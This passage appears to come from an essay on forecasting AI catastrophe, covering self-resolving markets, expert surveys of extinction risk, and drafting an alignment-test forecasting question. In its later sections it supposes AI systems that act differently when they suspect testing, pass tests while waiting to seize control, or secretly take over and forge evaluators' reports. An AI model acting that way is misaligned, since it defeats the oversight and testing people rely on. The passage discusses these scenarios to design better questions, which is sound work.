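Even when all the conditions hold, honesty is only one of the stable patterns. Everyone could repeat the same number, but then nobody would improve on anyone else's forecast and all payments would be zero. Everyone could also swap the meanings of yes and no. Srinivasan and colleagues consider these patterns less plausible than honesty and call for experiments to test the design.

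### Manipulation and late evidence

Peter McCluskey, who took part in the 2022 tournament, examined the design in a 2024 blog post, *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets*. He considers it a clear improvement on paying out at the closing price, which a rich enough manipulator could set at will. If M of N forecasters are manipulators, the chance that one of them makes the last forecast is M/N.

A few manipulators can still distort everyone's forecasts. If 10 of 100 forecasters will say 90% in order to frighten governments, and an honest last forecast would be 10%, the last forecast averages 18%. A forecaster who knows this and wants the largest payment should report 18% too. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several late forecasts to make payments less erratic, but the expected average would still be 18%. Using the median of the last eleven would protect the market better, since at least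 six of them would have to be manipulators, and the chance of that is well under 0.1%. The organizer could instead put trusted people at the end, but would have to find people whom both sides of the AI debate trust.

McCluskey also doubts that people will be honest if they are certain the market will never settle on the facts. He finds honesty more plausible when there is even a very small chance that it will. For AI takeover, that chance exists mainly in futures where people survive, so it would encourage honesty but also lower takeover forecasts a little.

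His most serious objection is about timing. The design rewards people for predicting what better-informed forecasters will say later, so somebody has to become better informed before the market closes. In a sudden takeover, the decisive evidence arrives only with the takeover itself, so no better-informed forecasts would come in time to reward someone who foresaw it. A sudden takeover defeats near-term questions for the same reason.

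If a takeover happens while the market is still open, forecasters again have a reason to report probabilities conditional on survival. Suppose someone gives AI a 20% chance of killing everyone, split evenly between a sudden takeover and one that follows years of visible trouble. They expect the market to close after the sudden takeover would have happened but before the slow one would. They will be paid only if the sudden takeover doesn't happen, so their best report is 0.10/0.90, or about 11%. Closing the market within a few weeks would nearly remove this bias but leave little time for anyone to learn anything.

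McCluskey thinks it more likely that weak evidence will accumulate before AI becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, for example about how quickly AI improves and how far the leading system pulls ahead of its rivals. The market would then reward forecasters who had anticipated that evidence. He accepts that the market would be biased against scenarios in which AI destroys humanity before anyone learns more, but he would rather have good incentives for some scenarios than for none.

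## Survey questions about AI catastrophe

Surveys avoid the problems of lost rewards and dead resolvers because nobody scores or settles the answers. Because of this, however, respondents lose nothing by being wrong, and survey designers have less reason to write detailed criteria. Unlike a trader, who can ask the market's creator, a survey respondent who wonders whether a bloodless takeover counts has to guess, and readers of the results can't tell what the guess was.

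### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The widely quoted claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of catastrophe comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. The researchers contacted everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022, and offered participants $50. They received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate.

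Nearly everyone answered a question about the long-run impact of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that it will exist at some point and divide 100% among five kinds of outcome for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Each respondent also got one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

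| Outcome in the 2023 survey | Respondents | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Extremely bad" impact, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from human inability to control future AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

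These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median answer for loss of control was twice as high, and the mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. The difference in means is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the 2022 survey found a gap in the same direction. Naming a mechanism may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking how likely extinction is if humans can't control AI.

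The "extremely bad" question had the lowest mean of the four, though it should probably have had the highest, because it assumes that very powerful AI arrives and also covers bad outcomes besides extinction and disempowerment. The format may explain part of this, since respondents could raise the probability of "extremely bad" only by lowering that of four other outcomes on the same screen. They may also have classified the same future differently across questions. Someone who expects AI systems to rule over comfortable, contented humans could call that both severe disempowerment and "on balance good".

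Adding a limit of 100 years lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Taken literally, this puts almost 90% of the risk in the next century. But respondents are inconsistent about when powerful AI will arrive. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, while those who answered about automating every occupation gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. If the later date were right, there would be nearly a 50% chance that full automation would not happen within the 100 years.

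Differences in wording among these four questions changed the mean answer by a factor of about two, but other changes can have a much larger effect. The Forecasting Research Institute found that college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower when it first showed them examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk in the form "1 in X".

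In *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*, Katja Grace (2025) doubts that researchers who answer 5% mean a much smaller probability. Someone who believed 0.0001% and wanted to give a whole number would enter 0 or 1. Researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI give similar or slightly higher numbers, even though they have had more time to think of other unlikely events. These are good reasons to think most respondents mean at least a few percent, but they don't show that this estimate is right.

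People who fear AI may also be more likely to take part. Grace's best evidence against this is that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%. She concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other outcomes, so the claim that "AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" overstates what the survey found.

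Some of the survey's other forecasts have turned out wrong. In 2023 the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years, but AI reached that point in three. The respondents underestimated AI, but this error is weaker evidence about the accuracy of their 5% for an "extremely bad" impact, because that forecast was conditional on powerful AI arriving, regardless of when.

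Even a long record of settled forecasts might not show who is right about small risks. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares two imaginary forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. Under the logarithmic score, each would need to make around a hundred million forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of getting the better score. That number is so large partly because the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, about 110,000 would be enough, which is still far more than anyone has made.

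### What respondents assume about alignment

None of the four questions specifies what to assume about efforts to prevent the catastrophe. Suppose two researchers agree that AI built with today's methods would have a 60% chance of taking over, and that there is an 80% chance that people or AI systems will solve alignment in time. One assumes today's methods and answers 60%, while the other accounts for the chance of a solution and answers 12%. The phrase "future AI advances" literally includes advances that let AI do alignment research, which favours the second reading, but respondents could have used either.

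*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. The survey adapted the question about AI advances by adding a parenthetical with the word "unimpeded". Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers who were asked the original question. An instruction to ignore possible obstacles would probably raise the answer, but this comparison can't show by how much, because the audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, picked from ranges instead of entering a number, and answered more than two years later.

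A November 2020 poll on the discussion site LessWrong stated its assumptions about alignment work. Participants gave the chance that AGI would cause an existential catastrophe if everyone working on alignment continued, and the chance if the existing alignment community stopped. One participant answered 53% and 93%, which implies that the community had a 43% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen (1 − 53/93). Another objected that people who build AI systems would work on alignment anyway to make their products useful. A third said they had misread the question as being about a world where nobody cares about safety.

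The poll's other definitions were equally short. AGI meant a unified system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. An arms race meant that, two years before superintelligent AGI, at least two leading projects were competing and each was within two years of the other's technology. The arms race definition is much more precise than "Will there be an arms race?", but people can apply it only after superintelligence exists, and by then they may not be able to.

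To measure how suddenly AI would transform the economy, the poll's organizer asked whether world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one year. The original version mistakenly referred to output *growth* doubling. After a reader pointed out that growth doubles when it goes from 0.5% to 1% a year, the organizer added corrected questions. Another participant thought AI might well kill everyone before the economy grew that fast, in which case neither doubling would happen and the question can't be answered using this definition.

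Several of the poll's questions were logically linked, so participants could check whether their answers were consistent. One participant intuitively put the risk at 41% if the economy took off suddenly, but calculated that their other three answers implied 47.6%. Survey designers can use such checks even when the outcome will never be known, although consistent answers can still be wrong.

### Newer surveys

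Grace's team ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 she wrote that the results were coming soon. Traders on Manifold were still waiting for them in March 2026.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked, among other questions, "What worries you most about AI?" The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from the answers that AI researchers are mostly not concerned about this threat.

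The two results are compatible. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. An open question shows what comes to respondents' minds, and it avoids suggesting extinction to people who had never considered it. But it can't show how likely respondents think extinction is. Grace also points out that the response rate to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey was only 4%.

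In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question about AI advances, word for word (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. When asked for the most likely cause, the models chose loss of control 88% of the time.

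Kauk doesn't treat the models' answers as independent judgements. The models probably learned from published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or similar sources. Asking AI systems is therefore a poor substitute for a new survey of researchers, and someone who read only the models' answers would think there was far more agreement than there is.

### Expert panels with dated questions

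The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. Many of its questions have deadlines and resolution criteria. In the first three rounds, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Grace's survey takes about 15 minutes.

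Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey round from May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, not counting anyone born during that time. Experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

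| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Stating the scenario removes one source of confusion, since respondents no longer have to combine their views on AI progress with their views on its dangers. (The gap between the rows doesn't show how much slowing AI down would help, for the same reason as with the Metaculus forecasts by AGI's arrival date.) But the definition excludes takeovers that kill few people, which the 2023 survey's "disempowerment" included, so the 10% here and the 5% there are estimates of different outcomes.

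The LEAP definition also differs from the one in Metaculus's Ragnarök series, although both use a 10% threshold and a five-year period. Ragnarök requires the population to shrink by 10%. World population currently grows by about 4% in five years, so a catastrophe would have to cause extra deaths equal to about 14% of the population. The LEAP wording ignores births. Nearly 4% of people die in any five years, so if ordinary deaths count, a catastrophe from any cause needs to kill only a little over 6% more.

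LEAP's experts also gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. If that happened, they gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Together, these forecasts imply about a 15% chance of such an event by 2031.

This looks low beside a study of 272 experts described in *New paper: Prioritizing risks from AI*. Those experts considered 24 types of AI risk and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above

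1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85

or 85%. If they were all different descriptions of the same few disasters, it could be just over 10%. Respondents may also have been thinking mostly of intangible impacts, which LEAP's question left out and which no resolver could measure.

Because LEAP has resolution criteria, the institute can rule on events as they happen. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute decided this didn't count, because the models had already been released.

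In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the AGI question resolves by whether more than half the panel agrees that AGI exists. Experts gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. The much-quoted median of 2050 assumes that it does. Without that assumption, the median is around 2057, because a 50% overall probability corresponds to the 62.5th percentile of the conditional distribution (0.5/0.8), which falls between the median of 2050 and the upper quartile of 2065. An AI takeover that killed the panel would prevent the vote, so experts who expect AGI to kill everyone quickly have a reason to answer below 80%.

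A forecast of how a panel will vote is easy to misreport as the probability of the outcome itself. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what share of the panel would say that AI in 2030 most resembled the rapid scenario. The experts' average was 23%, which the institute first presented as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected this after criticism, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). A panelist should answer 23% if they are certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", but also if they think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that no one will.

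### Markets that resolve by a survey

A market on the results of a survey about AI catastrophe can pay its traders before any catastrophe occurs. It forecasts opinions about the risk, and its resolution criteria still need to specify the survey, the question and the type of average, such as the mean or median.

Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) asks whether the median for "extremely bad" will be above 5% in the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The creator listed surveys from 2016 and 2022 and guessed the next might come in 2028. But Grace's team had already run the 2023 survey and published it in January 2024. Its median was exactly 5%, so the answer was no if that survey counted as "next". Some traders bet no partly for this reason. In March 2026, days before the market was due to close, the creator ruled that only the 2024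 survey would count and extended the deadline. The price was 69% in May.

Respondents had completed the 2024 survey long before then, so Grace's team may already have known the answer that traders were betting on. The threshold also makes the market a crude measure of opinion. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. The 20% who fell between those thresholds probably mostly answered exactly 5%, so the median could stay at 5% even if opinion shifted a lot. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9% while the median stayed at 5%.

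Which survey question the market uses matters just as much. A trader asked the market's creator to confirm that it wouldn't use the question about losing control of AI. The median answer to that question was 10% in both 2022 and 2023, so a market based on it would almost certainly resolve yes if the median stayed the same.

A second Manifold market, which stood at 19% in February 2026, resolves to the average p(doom) across all surveys from 2025, weighted by sample size. Its description gave the current figure as 5–10%, which matches the medians in Grace's survey. In January 2026, the creator clarified that the market would use each survey's mean. For the 2023 question about AI advances, using the mean instead of the median raises the answer from 5% to 16.2%. The criteria also require a survey question specifically about extinction, which might exclude every version that adds "disempowerment".

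Without any surveys in 2025, the market would have resolved N/A, unless its creator carried out a tentative plan to question random people at a machine learning conference. The choice of conference could then have decided the result, since the Harvard audience's average was three times that of the AI researchers.

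## A worked example: drafting one question in full

Forecasters who agree about everything that will happen could still give very different probabilities for "Will the alignment problem be solved by 2040?" A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten had the same trouble with a contest question about AI-created songs, with estimates ranging from about 80% to 5% depending on what counted as AI-created.

A redraft can start by listing the main ways the world could look in 2040 and deciding how the question should resolve in each. The last column shows an imaginary forecaster's beliefs.

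| Future | Resolution | Resolver | Forecaster's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody builds advanced AI | Annulled | Council | 15% |
| A long pause stops development first | Annulled | Council | 5% |
| People solve alignment | Yes | Council | 5% |
| AI solves it, and people can check the solution | Yes | Council | 20% |
| AI reports a solution that no one can check | No | Council | 10% |
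| People keep control of advanced AI without a solution | No | Council | 25% |
| AI takes over and some people survive | No | Surviving council members or their successors | 10% |
| AI kills everyone | No | Nobody | 10% |

This forecaster could reasonably answer the original question with 5% if only people's solutions count, 25% if AI solutions also count when people can check them, or 35% if every reported solution counts. In the table, a solution that no one can check counts as a no, because a resolver couldn't tell it from a false report.

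### Step 1: a measurable criterion

Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* recommends replacing "Will Congress do a good job?" with a question about whether its approval rating will be above 40% on a given date. Alignment has no comparable measure, so some question writers have used announcements instead. *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* (NMorrison, 2023) asks about the challenges of superintelligence alignment, with a deadline of 30 June 2027. Forecasters gave this a 1% chance in September 2025.

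Metaculus advises against criteria that depend on someone saying particular words, because people under pressure tend to choose vague ones. Manifold has a question on whether OpenAI will publicly state that it doesn't know how to safely align a superintelligence. In an attempt to allow for vague wording, its criteria count an informal remark by a senior leader, but only if the company's other leaders don't contest it. Forecasters still have to predict what executives will say in interviews.

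Naming a judge doesn't remove the problem either. Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* is about OpenAI's 2023 project to solve superintelligence alignment within four years. A trader and the market's creator discussed whether success meant solving the core challenges as Yudkowsky saw them or as OpenAI did.

A test of behaviour avoids these arguments. After the first step, the text is:

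> Will the most capable AI system in use in 2039 pass outside tests of whether it stays within the limits people set?
>
> Testers give the system tasks that it could finish more easily by breaking a stated limit. They complete 10,000 runs in which they tell the system it is being tested and 10,000 in which there is no evidence that it suspects a test. The system passes if it breaks a limit in at most four runs of each kind.

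Both kinds of run are necessary because some models behave better when they have information about the test. The criteria allow up to four violations in each half to account for chance. If the runs are independent, a system that commits a violation once in 1,000 runs has only about a 3% chance of passing each half, while one that does so once in 10,000 runs has more than a 99% chance. If no violations were allowed, the better system would have a 63% chance of failing each half.

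The criteria don't list the tasks, because a developer could train a system on them. Rethink Priorities describes a simpler case of gaming, on a Polymarket question about how often the musician Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. Deleted tweets lowered the count. Someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars on a livestream and offered more if he deleted tweets. He deleted a lot of them, and one trader made at least $30,000.

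Asking about 2039 also avoids the ambiguity of "by 2040", which could mean the start or the end of that year. The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had to change "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025" after trading began.

### Step 2: an attribution clause

AI systems already do a growing share of research, so a question that credited only people would depend on how the resolver divided the credit. The next addition is:

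> It does not matter whether people, AI systems or both developed the methods that made the system safe. Two organizations independent of the developer must each run the full tests, and their staff must be able to check the results without relying on the developer's AI systems.

Nobody has to understand why the methods work to resolve the question, which makes it easier to settle. But for the same reason, a yes is evidence about the system's behaviour and doesn't prove what the system's goals are.

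### Step 3: a dated AGI trigger

So far, a weak system could pass in a world where nobody had built AGI, and the question would resolve yes without telling anyone much about alignment. A trigger prevents this:

> The question counts only if AGI is in use on January 1, 2039, publicly or inside a company. AGI means an AI system that does at least 90% of the tasks people are paid to do on computers as well as a typical professional. If nobody has tested this, the resolver decides from the available evidence. An AI takeover before 2040 also satisfies this condition.

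Metaculus advises against making one question depend on another, since readers may never look at the linked criteria. Linking to Metaculus' own question about general AI would be shorter, but copying its criteria into the new question gives forecasters a chance to notice ambiguities.

The trigger needs a fallback because developers may never run the required tests. A trader in a Manifold market on "weak AGI" doubted that any developer would keep SAT mathematics questions out of its training data just to satisfy Metaculus' criteria.

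The harder the trigger is to meet, the more likely the council is to annul the question. The LEAP panel's stricter definition has an implied median of about 2057, so using it would make annulment more likely than not. Metaculus forecasters give general AI at least a 75% chance of arriving before 2037, so a trigger about as hard as theirs would leave at most a 25% chance of annulment. That upper limit is well above the roughly 8% of questions that Metaculus has historically annulled, according to Bosse and colleagues.

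### Step 4: a line of succession

> A council of five people, living on at least three continents, decides by majority vote between January 1 and June 30, 2040. Each member names two successors in advance. If fewer than three members or successors can serve, Metaculus' administrators decide. If they can't, any group of people that still has the question and the forecasts may decide later. No AI system may vote.

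Metaculus doesn't let authors give themselves or other users the power to resolve a question, so using a council for this one would require permission.

The council has six months so that testers can correct mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a Kalshi market on how many people had watched the 2025 Oscars. The *New York Times* published a preliminary figure within minutes of the ceremony and a higher one the next day. Kalshi resolved the market using the first article, so traders who had predicted the final figure lost.

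The ban on AI votes is there because AI systems that had taken over would be judging themselves.

### Step 5: an annulment rule

> The council annuls the question only if the AGI condition fails. If AI systems have gained control over humanity's future against human wishes, or have killed everyone, the question resolves no, whatever the tests showed. It also resolves no if nobody completes the tests.

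Annulment wastes forecasters' work. About 1,300 people forecast on a 2025 Metaculus question about whether US residents would be able to order Starbucks delivery through a major AI interface, and gave it a 75% chance, before Metaculus annulled it. Metaculus also annulled a question with 185 forecasters about when an AI program would be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts. An Astral Codex Ten reader who had particularly liked the Starbucks question concluded that the hardest part is asking the right question, with all the necessary exceptions.

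A platform can avoid some annulments by resolving a question to a probability. If no clear result appeared, Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* was to resolve to its creator's estimate of the probability that an existing AI system could have outperformed the community. Traders would then be paid according to one person's opinion.

The word "control" is still open to dispute. In January 2026 the United States bombed Venezuela, captured its president and announced that it would run the country. Astral Codex Ten recounts that a market on Polymarket about whether America would invade nevertheless resolved no, under criteria that defined an invasion as an offensive intended to establish control over some part of Venezuela. A council could have a similar argument about an AI system that ran every ministry but never declared itself in charge.

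### Step 6: what the probability means

> The forecast is the probability that the system passes and AI has not taken over, given that AGI is in use or AI has taken over. Forecasters should count extinction as a no, although they would never receive a score for it. The forecast is not the probability that alignment is solved or that humanity survives.

The imaginary forecaster gives 25% to the futures that resolve yes and 20% to those that the council annuls, so the right answer is

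0.25 / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.31

or 31%. If the forecaster cared only about scores, and so left out extinction, the answer would be 0.25/0.70, or about 36%. A reader who wants the chance that all this happens, without assuming AGI, has to multiply 31% by the 80% chance that the question counts, which gives back 25%.

### The final text

Metaculus' *Question Template* separates the criteria from optional fine print and includes a log of changes, which would be useful for a question that stays open for 13 years. In a similar layout, and with a sentence about its purpose, the question becomes:

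> **Title:** Will the most capable AI system in use in 2039 pass outside tests of whether it stays within the limits people set?
>
> **Purpose:** To find out whether people can verify that very capable AI systems stay within the limits people set. The council uses this purpose only where the criteria give no answer.
>
> **Resolution criteria:** The council annuls the question if AGI is not in use on January 1, 2039, unless AI systems take over or kill everyone before 2040. Otherwise, the question resolves yes if (a) during 2039, two organizations independent of the developer each find that the system breaks a stated limit in at most 4 of 10,000 runs where they announce the test, and at most 4 of 10,000 where nothing suggests that the system suspects a test; and (b) AI systems have not gained control over humanity's future against human wishes by January 1, 2040. It resolves no in every other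 case.
>
> **Fine print:** Breaking the limit must make each task easier. People or AI systems may have developed the safety methods, but the testers' staff must be able to check the results without the developer's AI systems. AGI means an AI system that does at least 90% of paid computer tasks as well as a typical professional. If nobody has tested this, the council decides whether a system qualifies. The council has five members on at least three continents and votes by June 30, 2040. If it can't vote, the members' named successors, Metaculus' administrators, or any group of people with the question and the forecasts may decide, in that order. No AI system may vote.
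>
> **Reading the forecast:** The forecast assumes that AGI is in use or AI has taken over. Extinction counts as no.

### Companion questions

Metaculus suggests breaking up a theme that is too vague for one question. Its example is whether the US will decline as a world power, which becomes separate questions about the country's rank by GDP, the dollar's position as a reserve currency and the size of the national debt. The alignment question needs at least five companions:

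- Will AGI be in use on January 1, 2039?
- If the system passes, will the council credit AI with most of the safety research?
- Will AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes before 2040?
- Before 2039, will the developers of the five most capable AI systems all stop their largest training runs for at least two years?
- Before January 1, 2029, will an independent evaluator find that the most capable public model breaks limits in no more than 1% of runs, both when it announces the test and when nothing suggests that the model suspects one?

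The first question gives readers the number they need to remove the AGI assumption. It also serves as a forecast of annulment. Rethink Priorities notes that the prediction market Augur sold contracts that paid out if a question proved invalid, which let traders insure themselves and gave them a reason to look for faults in the wording.

The question about a pause has to specify who stops and for how long. A Metaculus question copied in Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* counted a pause of any length, even one day, by any of the three companies, as long as the company cited safety and stopped all training runs above a certain size.

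The near-term question, set for 2029, pays forecasters within about two years and measures a smaller version of what the main question measures. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rates were far above 1%, so a pass would be a large change.

Companion questions may also improve forecasts on the main one. For each of 500 questions, Bosse and colleagues gave an AI forecaster extra research and forecasts on three to five related questions. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Some of the improvement may be due to the extra research, which they carried out two days later. Rethink Priorities warns that too many similar questions spread forecasters' attention thinly, which is a reason to stop at about five.

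### Three difficult futures

Suppose the leading system of 2039 passes every test because it is waiting for a better opportunity to take control, which it does in 2043. The council would already have resolved the question yes in early 2040. A later deadline would not solve this, since the system could wait longer. A question writer can only state in the text, as was done here, that the forecast is about tests.

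In a second future, AI systems secretly take over in 2037 and control the testing organizations' computers. They produce two excellent reports, and the council wrongly resolves the question yes. The requirement that staff check the results would help only if the staff had computers the AI systems couldn't reach. If people later discovered the deception, Metaculus could correct the resolution, provided it still existed and anyone was free to run it.

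The third future is a good one. For years, AI systems have done what people asked, and they have cured disease X. But the best of them suspects it is being tested in almost every run, so nobody can complete 10,000 runs in which it doesn't. The question resolves no, just as it would after a takeover, so a low forecast isn't necessarily a forecast of disaster. The imaginary forecaster puts 69% on no, but only 25 points of that come from takeover or extinction.

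### Precise wording and the intent behind it

The final text is dozens of times as long as the original question, and more words don't always bring a question closer to what its author wanted to know. Questions about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad show this, because several people wrote criteria for the same achievement. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes a company researcher who said the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet.

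Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required evidence that people outside the developer could run the model, and it resolved "no" ten days after the announcement. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relied on verification from the committee of the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest for AI systems, and the trading firm XTX Markets. Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* likewise resolves "yes" only if one of two AI mathematics competitions shows that an AI has won. That market stood at 15% in August 2026, more than a year after OpenAI's announcement, so someone who read only its title would badly underestimate AI.

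The Manifold market that changed its title had much looser criteria. It resolved yes if either Yudkowsky or the AI researcher Paul Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded at the task they had discussed. Traders argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the previous year's problems. Christiano then explained that the AI had to be built before the olympiad, and one of the traders thanked him. This worked because the market measured Christiano's opinion and he was available to give it, which he might not be in 2040.

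Yudkowsky earlier objected to the Grand Challenge's rule that the AI must be open source, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle". The redrafted alignment question has a similar obstacle, because it requires the developer to let two outside organizations test its best system. If the developer refuses, the question resolves no even if the system is safe.

A contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile failed in this way. According to Rethink Priorities, the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched a missile, but the department declined to confirm the details, so the contract resolved no. Traders seem to have bet on the launch itself, so the price was still informative, but those who were right about the launch lost money. Forecasters on the alignment question who expect a refusal will instead lower their forecasts, which will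 then reflect how open they expect the developer to be.

The question could let the council decide that an untested system would have passed. That would be closer to the intent, but forecasters would then have to predict the opinions of five people in 2040. It seems better to keep the strict rule and use the purpose sentence only for cases that the criteria leave open.

Some of those cases will always remain. Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody can specify every possible state of the world in advance, and discusses a proposal to have language models write pages of edge cases. The models could help find gaps in a draft, but forecasters would have to read whatever the author added, and Metaculus advises removing any complication that doesn't make a question more insightful. *Forecasting newsletter #4/2025* (2025) predicts that almost every way of resolving questions will sometimes fail.

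An author can test the balance before the question opens by asking several forecasters to read the draft and write down how it resolves in each of the eight futures in the table. If they disagree about any of the futures, the draft needs another clause or a clearer one. It has too many clauses if forecasters give up before they reach the detailed criteria.
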